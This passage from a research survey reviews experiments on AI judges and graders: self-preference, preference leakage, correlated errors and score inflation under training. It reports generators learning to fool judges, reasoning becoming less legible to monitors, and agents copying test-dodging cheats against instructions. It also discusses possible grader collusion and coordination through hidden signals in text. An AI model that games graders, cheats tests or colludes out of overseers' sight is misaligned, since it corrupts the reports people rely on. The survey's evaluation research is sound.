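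The shifts were small. In Kim and Choi's example, the relative likelihood of two animals' names changes by about 7%. In four of the 17 successful combinations, the animal that the student named when asked hardly changed. Kim and Choi also report that judges that favor undesirable answers, such as rude or harsh ones, can affect what students say. The scores measured how likely each text was under the judge model, rather than being marks out of ten that the judge was asked to give.

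For a coach built on the generator's own base, the implication is that checking its comments for leaked answers is not enough if its scores also train the generator. The scores can carry a preference that nobody wrote down. If the same coach then grades the finished work, it may reward its own preference and report an improvement that no reader would notice. A final grader from another model family is a sensible precaution. (It is no cure for preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its relatives' output.)

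These experiments show much less about ordinary written feedback. They all changed the student's weights, which a comment read during a session does not do. They also transmitted a general preference that the researchers had planted, not the answer to a test question. Written comments can spread a coach's preferences more simply, by stating them.

### Tracing which scores reach the learner

A developer can look for some kinds of leakage by tracing where scores go in the software. *PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit for an AI counsellor that keeps learning while it works with simulated clients. The open model Qwen3-32B writes five possible replies at each turn and also judges them. Its judgments determine which reply the client receives and later help train the counsellor. Separate feedback, based on the client's responses, adjusts which counselling techniques the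 system prefers for that client. The published scores come from a different model, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which grades the finished transcripts.

The audit checks whether Gemini's scores ever enter the learning process. Yan and colleagues list the places to look: the prompts, the stored values for each technique, the estimates for each client, the store of training comparisons and the formula that training minimises. They also record the order of the calls and which version of the counsellor produced each transcript, so that somebody can later check that the scores were kept separate from learning. The audit takes little effort and is easy to copy, but they do not report a result for each item.

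Even if an audit finds no published scores in the feedback, the counsellor can still learn to do well on the published measures. The feedback it learns from includes ratings of the client's mood, the session and the working relationship, and the published results include the same kinds of rating, in some cases from the same questionnaires. The two judges also agree to some extent, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.63 on the four measures reported. Yan and colleagues warn that this agreement doesn't make the feedback independent or clinically valid, and that the improvement might not persist with another simulator.

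Another limitation is that the counsellor was scored on the same 100 simulated clients it had learned from, which is a problem for the same reason that a retest on the same problem is. Each transcript came from a version fixed before that session began, so the system could not go back and improve a completed session. But it could use what it had learned from earlier sessions with the same group, and the researchers say the results don't establish how it would do with new clients.

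Three experts with backgrounds in psychology also rated dialogues from 25 simulated cases without knowing which system had produced them. They gave PsyEvo 4.10 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.58 for the better of two rival systems, although they often disagreed with one another. They didn't rate a version of PsyEvo with its learning switched off, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the learning improved the counselling. Gemini did score such a comparison, in which turning off the training of the reply writer lowered the overall score from 7.68 to 7.51.

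## Experiments on training against a grader's verdicts

When a generator trains on a grader's verdicts, an error in those verdicts can affect every later answer, including those the grader never sees. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far scores can diverge from correctness when a model trains on its own judgments.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. When it accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, the two formed a training pair. The model was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes answers like the accepted one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely.

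Zhou also used a program to compare the model's final answers with the correct numbers on 1,319 test problems not used in training. Neither the generator nor the judge ever saw the correct numbers. Over three training runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. Without this separate check, a developer would have believed that the model solved 94% of the problems.

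Most of this gap existed before training. The untrained model already passed 72% of its answers when only 21% were right, a gap of 0.51. Training widened the gap to 0.74, making the judge even less reliable, and did not teach the generator any arithmetic.

A control run shows that the judge's verdicts caused the gap to widen. Zhou kept the training method and the data the same but rewarded answers that matched the correct number. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap barely changed. In the corresponding run that rewarded the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not improve.

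The generator's wrong answers became more convincing after training. On a sample of 128 test problems, the untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The wrong answers that passed were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter on average than before, so the generator had not simply learned to pad its work.

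### The gap formula

Two kinds of answer pass the judge: right answers that it recognises and wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. If the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

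Before training, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.507, which matches the pass rate of 0.716 minus the accuracy of 0.209. After training, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers in one run. The formula then gives about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735.

The formula has to hold, so this check confirms only that the published figures are consistent. The formula is more useful for showing how large the gap can get. A false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. That maximum is 80 points for a generator that is right 20% of the time and 16 points for one that is right 84% of the time.

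Zhou's other results fit this limit. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiment by requiring an answer format that left the generator almost no room to reason. When the same model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy on a harder variant of the problems was 0.84, and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, initial accuracy was 0.89, and the judge's pass rate ended slightly below the true score.

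Even when the gap is small, the judge can miss many of the mistakes. In the run with 84% accuracy, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The average score was nearly right because there were few wrong answers.

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system, which would make few mistakes in school arithmetic. The results matter more for tasks that a model often gets wrong, though even there, training may not always inflate the score. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. The five runs differed only in the random choices made during each run.

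### Why a panel of judges failed

In the essay experiment, a fresh copy of the judge stayed close to the human raters. In this one, the trained generator's mistakes also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
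| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did. In the run shown, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers (the average over three runs was 65%) and only about 64% of the right ones, so its verdict was a poor indicator of whether an answer was right. Three judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. The members' mistakes therefore overlapped, but the panel would have performed poorly even without the overlap because two of its members accepted nearly everything.

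When the panel was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

Zhou explains this by assuming that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible then raises every judge's acceptance rate. Stricter voting can't separate wrong answers from right ones that look equally plausible. Combining metrics did help in the translation experiments, so a panel can be worth having when its members make different mistakes, though choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will.

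### Making the judge answer first

When instructed to solve the problem independently before scoring the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers in the sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and counted the generator's answer as right only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the generator's answer throughout.

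Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the generator says 24. A judge that works independently will usually get 18 and reject the 24. If it mistakenly gets 16, it will still reject the 24. It accepts the wrong answer only if its own mistake also leads to 24. Its false-positive rate therefore can't be higher than its error rate on the same problems.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, which puts the ceiling for independent work at 7%. The 71.9% under the earlier instruction is about ten times that, so the generator's answer must have influenced the judge's supposed recalculation. The 1.2% is well below the ceiling because two faulty calculations rarely produce the same number.

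The remedy was also tested as a training reward. In three new runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test sample. However, the generator's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat.

The test favoured the remedy because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the same model solved about 20% as a generator with its reasoning suppressed. A developer who lets both roles reason freely will not have such a large gap. Extra computation may also explain part of the benefit. In the runs with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the model that solved the problems independently could write 2,048. The remedy also needs an answer that a program can match, which rules out essays and research reports.

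### When the judge can't solve the problem

A judge's own answer is useful only if the judge is good at the task. Zhou found this in a programming test that involved no training, in which the judge chose among 16 programs for each problem. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23, but for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

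In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence mathematically. They assume that a reference-free judge works out its own answer, even if it never writes it down, and accepts the generator's answer if the two agree. On a question with four options, a judge that picks the right option 60% of the time will accept a right answer 60% of the time. Its mistakes are spread over three wrong options, so it will accept any particular wrong answer about 13% of the time. A judge that picks the right option only 25% of the time accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict doesn't help distinguish them.

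If c is the judge's chance of solving the question and k is the number of options, the probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

½ + (ck − 1) ÷ (2(k − 1))

This gives 0.73 for the judge with 60% accuracy and 0.5, which is chance, for the one with 25%. The true figure will be lower if the judge and the generator tend to choose the same wrong option. The model doesn't apply where checking is easier than solving, such as when a judge can run a program or test one step of a proof.

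Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet as the judge. It solved 27% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions, where guessing would give 20%, and its scores separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (0.49). On factual questions, it solved 57% and its scores were usable (0.74).

In another experiment, judges decided which changes to an AI agent's written instructions to keep. On the mathematics questions, the agent's final score was 24% with a judge that had failed the coin-toss test, 35% when changes were accepted at random, and 36% when the correct answers were used to decide. A judge that had passed the test on factual questions kept no harmful changes but rejected many good ones, and the agent's final score was 83%, no better than the 88% from random choices. Each condition had only two or three runs, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little.

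Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tried Zhou's remedy with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in 12 rounds of eight, and the best two from each round served as a starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from Claude Opus 4.8's judgment and half from tests visible to the search. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct. Sonnet's weights never changed, so the experiment applied selection pressure without training.

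In one task, the program had to merge intervals that touch or overlap. Many programs also merged intervals that did not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. Opus found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason to give full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. When Opus had to write its own program before judging, the number fell to zero in both runs.

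On a task about reading durations from text, the same remedy raised the number of overrated programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus's own program wrongly accepted badly formed input, and the generator was selected for agreeing with that mistake. In one run, the final programs averaged 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as Opus's program, while the grader gave them 0.99.

Gozel recommends asking a judge to solve the task several times before trusting it. This check cost pennies in these experiments, but it needs more than a few attempts to be reliable. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its perfect result with the remedy was partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and even without the remedy it overrated only 4 of 96 programs. A model that is more capable in general can therefore be a worse judge of a particular task.

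Gozel examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation packages, which developers copy, and found that none of the 24 relevant configurations used this remedy. Nine used the kind of instruction that had failed in Zhou's experiment. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders and so has a commercial interest in the finding, but the programs and tests are public, so others can check the counts.

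### Judges that reason before scoring

For tasks with no single answer to match, developers increasingly train models with judges that reason at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with ones that score immediately in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. The reasoning judges also learned from the large model's written reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a generator, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained generator's answers.

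The generators trained with judges that did not reason showed ordinary reward hacking. Most of them eventually got close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving the judge a detailed rubric for each request, or penalising the generator for moving far from its original behaviour, did not prevent it either.

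With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising. The judges' agreement with the gold standard before training would not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the reasoning judge led to much higher gold-standard scores. Judges trained to reason briefly allowed more reward hacking than those that reasoned longer.

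The researchers then inspected roughly 100 answers from the generator with the best-studied results, which was built on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that it had learned to consistently write text that influenced the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. Its gold-standard score had improved dramatically without a matching improvement in usefulness.

These answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares answers from different models. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the small generator beat the benchmark's baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing, ranking above Google's much larger Gemini 2.5. Generators built on two Qwen models did worse, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

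The small judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's scores and reasoning, so it was not an anchor in the sense used here. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without access to that reasoning, the generators no longer kept high scores from the gold-standard judge. One possible explanation is that a small judge that has learned to reason like the large one can be fooled in the same ways, so a generator that learns to fool the small judge also fools the large one. GPT-4.1 is not a very independent check either, since OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. The only independent check came from people reading the answers, and they found the problem quickly.

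Developers can also use a model to monitor a generator's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper on OpenAI's models, reported that including such a monitor in the reward could improve behaviour when the training pressure was light. Stronger pressure can make the reasoning less informative to the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training can partly reverse this effect. In one experiment, the share of cheating that a monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

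### Graders that change with the generator

In the experiments by Zhou and by Liu and colleagues, a generator that keeps training has time to find a fixed grader's weaknesses. Updating the grader during training might correct those weaknesses, but it could also let the standard drift. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to update the grader without that drift. Their grader combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault. A search program adjusts the combination to match the known assessments of ten reference items and to stay consistent with the consensus on a larger set of unlabelled outputs. At the same time, the agent's skills, which are reusable procedures, change to score well on the current grader. A separate anchor, which the grader has no access to, checks whether the grader is still measuring the right thing.

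The researchers compared the agent's improvement under the changing grader with its improvement when the same process used the correct answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric. On held-out tasks in programming, database queries and report writing, the changing grader produced 88% to 110% as much improvement. Results above 100% could come from chance or an imperfect rubric, so they don't necessarily mean that the grader was better than the correct answers.

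The safeguards were necessary. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ones that tied the grader to its anchors, the grader became a detector that no longer measured anything useful. In the report-writing task, the agent learned to exploit the rubric, and a judge outside the loop detected this. Adding one detector fixed the problem, and another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. This figure is weaker evidence than the programming results because the judge was again a model, and Zhou's experiment shows that an outside model can make the same mistakes as a grader.

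Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, went further and gave the loop no correct answers. One DeepSeek model both does office tasks, such as updating records across several applications, and checks the results, with separate instructions for each role. The checker reads the worker's account, but also opens the files and inspects the state of the applications. Its findings lead to changes in both sets of instructions.

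A spreadsheet task shows why the checker's instructions might need to change. An early version of the checker confirmed that a budget had the right labels and column headings. A later version retrieved the expense and revenue cells so that the totals could be checked against them. A better check can show that an earlier draft was the best one, even if the worker produces nothing new.

To limit drift, a reviewer with fixed instructions compares the old and new checkers' reports on the same outputs. The new checker replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its report regardless of the order in which the two are shown. A change to the worker's instructions is kept only if the checker picks an output produced with that change, so the worker gets no credit when the checker picks an old draft.

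On the benchmark's official checks, which the loop never used, the pass rate across 600 tasks rose from 22.3% for a single attempt to 37.0%. Using the original checker to pick the best of six attempts gave 31.2%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. A comparison system that could use the official scores while it worked reached 42.6%, but this figure overstates its performance because the same scores then graded its final output.

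The work clearly improved, but changing the checker may have contributed little. When Lin and colleagues kept the checker's instructions fixed and let only the worker's change, the pass rate was 35.4%. The 1.6-point difference from the full system is smaller than the variation between runs of either version. On a separate set of banking tasks, the full system reached 49.5% and the version with a fixed checker reached 47.1%. The worker got most of the benefit with a grader that inspected the work closely and kept the same standard throughout.

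## Experiments on related models as graders, and on collusion

When one model both does the work and checks it, as in the DeepSeek experiment on office tasks, the checker may pass a faulty result for several reasons that can produce the same score. Suppose a report says a company's sales grew by 20% when the report's own figures give 12%, and a grader from the same model family gives it full marks. The grader may have made the same arithmetic mistake as the writer, which is a shared blind spot. It may have rated the report's familiar wording and layout so highly that the error barely affected the grade, which is self-preference. Or it may have detected the error and left it out of the verdict because of who wrote the report. That would be collusion, in which the grader and the writer act together, by agreement or shared disposition, against whoever relies on the grade.

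A researcher can separate these explanations by putting the same error into an unrelated model's report, and by showing the grader the original report under an unrelated model's name:

| Explanation | Same error in an unrelated model's report | Original report under an unrelated model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Missed | Missed |
| Self-preference | Penalised | Still excused |
| Collusion | Penalised | Penalised |

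This only works if the grader accepts the false name. A colluding grader that recognised its partner's style despite the false name would look like one with self-preference, so the researcher would also have to ask the grader to list the report's errors with no grade at stake.

### Self-preference and true quality

A judge that prefers its own answers may write better ones, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. The rate at which it picks its own answers therefore isn't enough to measure self-preference. Suppose a judge picks its own answer over a rival's in 70 of 100 pairs. If independent raters pick that model's answer in 65 of the pairs, self-preference accounts for 5 points, but if they pick it in 40, self-preference accounts for 30.

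In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor their own answers by comparing only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two models outside the group, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Each of the 20 then chose between its own answer and rivals' answers that had scored within a quarter of a point of it. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the same judge picked a designated answer when both came from other models.

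LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three were close to neutral, and more capable models were not reliably fairer.

A neutral result can also be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B showed almost no measured bias, but it hardly ever made the same choice when the order of the options was reversed, so it had no stable preference to measure.

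Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers. It can't do this completely, because each pair of rival answers enters the baseline both ways round. A preference for length raises the count when the longer answer is designated and lowers it when the shorter one is, so a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. This preference still inflates the grades the judge gives its own answers, but hiding the author's name won't help.

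"Equal quality" is approximate too. The two scoring models differed by more than a quarter of a point on about half of the answers. Three human experts reviewed cases chosen to be close, and they agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs about 80% of the time. The differences of 20 or 30 points are probably real, but the small ones could come from errors in matching the answers.

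Self-preference can be reduced without changing the judge. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

### A test against human ratings

*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing stories in Chinese with passages of English. Twelve models wrote the stories, and two of them, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also graded them without being told which model had written each one. Three people rated a sample of 180 short stories and 144 long ones. The score–truth gap for each story is the grader's score minus the average human rating, so high scores for a model's own stories don't count as bias if people rated those stories just as highly.

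On the short stories, scored on a 20-point scale, GPT-5.6-Sol's gap was 0.45 points larger for its own work than for work from other developers, and 0.52 points larger for stories by two other GPT models. The difference between those two figures could easily be chance, which suggests a preference for a style the GPT models share rather than recognition of its own text.

The sample included only 15 short stories by GPT-5.6-Sol. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not clearly prefer its own stories, and neither grader clearly preferred its own long stories. The long-story result is weak evidence of fairness, because the uncertainty range for GPT-5.6-Sol ran from about 1.4 points against itself to 1.5 points in its favour.

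Half a point is a meaningful difference because the 12 models' average scores on short stories span only 1.9 points. Even so, leaving out the GPT grader's scores for GPT models did not change the ranking.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, also found only slight favouritism. In this experiment, models trained to have different characters judged the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores even when it had no connection with the author, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. They were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

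When one grader coaches one generator, adding the same bonus to every draft's score doesn't affect which draft wins, as Wahi's example showed. But such a bonus can decide the winner in a comparison between generators from different families.

### Mistakes that models share

Correlated mistakes can make a judge favour its own answers even if it doesn't prefer its own style, as a reader's comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains. If a judge compares each answer with its own, as Chen and colleagues assume, a copy of the generator will agree with the generator more often than a different model would, so it will approve more of the generator's answers, including the wrong ones.

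Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this extends beyond copies. Accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the raw rate of agreement is a poor measure. The researchers started from a formula that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

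Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

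Nine judge models marked other models' open-ended answers to difficult questions in 14 subjects, without seeing the correct answers. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions were used to measure the models' true accuracy and how similar they were. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the two models scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice versions.

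Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real differences in accuracy, because accurate models resemble one another. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. They caution that this doesn't show that similarity causes higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

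Similarity also reduced the value of teaching. In 12 pairs of models, a larger model trained on labels from a smaller one gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. If this carries over to coaching, a model with different weaknesses from the generator's would be better at both coaching and grading, so a developer would not have to choose between a useful coach and an independent grader.

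Graders that make different mistakes from the model they grade may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in a larger collection. It also reports that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. A developer who chooses a grader from a different company could therefore still end up with a near copy of the model being graded.

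### How much a different family helps

The correlations vary with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from other studies, so the comparison is rough. If two graders' errors correlated at 0.77, the average in this study, rescoring the winner of a best-of-n selection with the second grader would remove only about a quarter of the inflation in its score.

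Majority voting does not necessarily help either. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

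Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Among the 15 open models they studied, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. Suppose the model that needs checking accepts 20% of false claims. With those correlations and some invented error rates for the checker, the formula gives:

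| Checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Using a grader from a different model family helps a little, but a small loss of accuracy cancels most of the benefit, so a more accurate grader from the same family can be the better choice. With one method, 9.8% of false claims were accepted by both models in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair matters far more than checking who made the models.

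These figures come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from the models' written verdicts. Both models judged fixed claims, and the correlation may be higher when a grader reads an argument that a related model wrote. In Zhou's experiment, training made wrong answers convincing to judges from several families, a risk that measurements on fixed claims leave out.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that requires no answer key. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In the researchers' example, two models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those six errors. It misses the other four because the models accept the false statement and reject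 the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer without an answer key. The test therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, and for models that answer consistently, that minimum can be close to zero no matter how often they are wrong.

### Judges related to the training data

A judge and a generator can have similar preferences because one was trained on the other's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the inflated score a judge gives a generator when the judge is related to the model that wrote the generator's training data. The judge may be that model, one may have been built from the other or trained on its output, or the two may belong to the same model family.

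The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. They did this with two kinds of student, neither of which had yet been trained to follow instructions. The three teacher models then judged the students' answers to new questions by comparing them with one another.

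Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time with GPT-4o as judge, but only 40% of the time with Gemini as judge. Each student's win rate averages 50% across the two judges, and each judge gives its own student a win rate 10 points above that average. Ten divided by 50 gives a preference leakage score of 20%.

The actual scores, averaged over two sets of questions, were:

| Pair of teachers acting as judges | Mistral student | Qwen student |
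|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score above 20% could reverse the result of a close contest. But every large score involves Gemini, and the method compares the judges only with each other. GPT-4o and Llama may each have graded the other's student fairly, or they may have shared a bias that cancelled out in the comparison. Researchers would need human ratings of the same answers to distinguish these explanations and to measure how much of the disagreement came from Gemini.

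The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the related teacher, and it was strongest in the smallest students and on subjective questions. Li and colleagues suggest that small models pick up repeated surface features, such as formatting, more readily than deeper features.

Judges had difficulty recognising their own students' work, so their bias towards it does not seem to depend on knowing who wrote it. By contrast, earlier research summarised in *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* found that the models best at recognising their own writing also favoured it most. Removing names from the answers would not stop preference leakage, nor would excluding the judge's own model from a ranking.

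A coach creates this relationship whenever its feedback becomes training data, as GPT-5's feedback did in the CriticGen project. The three judge models in Li and colleagues' experiment are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. A developer can measure it by having an unrelated judge, and preferably some people, compare the same answers.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Shared bad behaviour can arise without related weights or a cooperative grader. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the tasks were programming exercises with a faulty automated test. The instructions prohibited agents from getting around the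 test, but agents could report the fault.

When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained any examples. Examples made cheating far more common. According to Newsroom America, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

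Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. In experiments that changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, nearly every agent copied one marked as accepted, and most also copied one marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheats, 34% of agents still cheated afterward. Cheating also carried over to new problems, even when the record was empty. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

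Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see only its neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Newsroom America adds that warnings from honest agents limited the spread, and that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The models behind the 94% average therefore differed widely.

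The cheating spread among the agents through a shared record that showed them how to cheat. They weren't colluding with a grader, since an automated test can't collude and the AI reviewer was rejecting the cheats. This report calls such spread leakage, and it makes grading several agents together riskier than grading them one at a time. Even when a grader correctly rejects a trick, every agent that reads the rejection can learn it. Hiding rejected submissions from the other agents would be an obvious precaution, but it would also hide honest failures they could learn from.

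*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a different result from a much smaller test. Mawer planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on the project 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. Mawer attributes the difference to the acceptance rules. The test used one product and one project, so it shows that seeing a cheat isn't always enough to make an agent copy it, but not how often real teams would copy one.

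### Looking for deliberate favouritism

To demonstrate collusion, an experiment must show that a grader treats the same work differently because of who produced it. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* comes close. Reviewer models in the study read pieces of Python code, some with bugs, and decided whether to merge each one or send it for testing. Either decision could have a downside. The experiment kept the code the same but changed the name of the AI said to have written it.

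The reviewers showed no general tendency to favour related models. One treated its own family worst, OpenAI's gpt-oss treated its own family best, and neither Chinese nor American models systematically favoured models from their own country. Even the favourable treatment need not be collusion, since a reviewer may take a well-known name as evidence of the code's quality.

The reviewers also had no history with the supposed authors, whereas a coach has advised the writer, and a low final grade suggests that its advice was poor. To test whether that matters, a researcher could give a grader a draft with a known error and vary only whether the instructions describe the writer as a model it has coached or as a stranger. Another copy of the grader would list the draft's errors without grading it. If that copy reliably found the error, and the grader reported it for strangers but not for the model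 it had coached, the omission would be hard to explain as an inability to detect the error or a stylistic preference.

The test should include a condition in which the grader's reward depends on the pupil's final score. In Tirole's model, the inspector hides evidence because someone rewards him for it, and a grader rewarded in training for its pupils' success could learn to hide evidence too, without any agreement between them. Models might also coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary-looking text, which someone reading the transcript would miss.

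## Observations of systems in use
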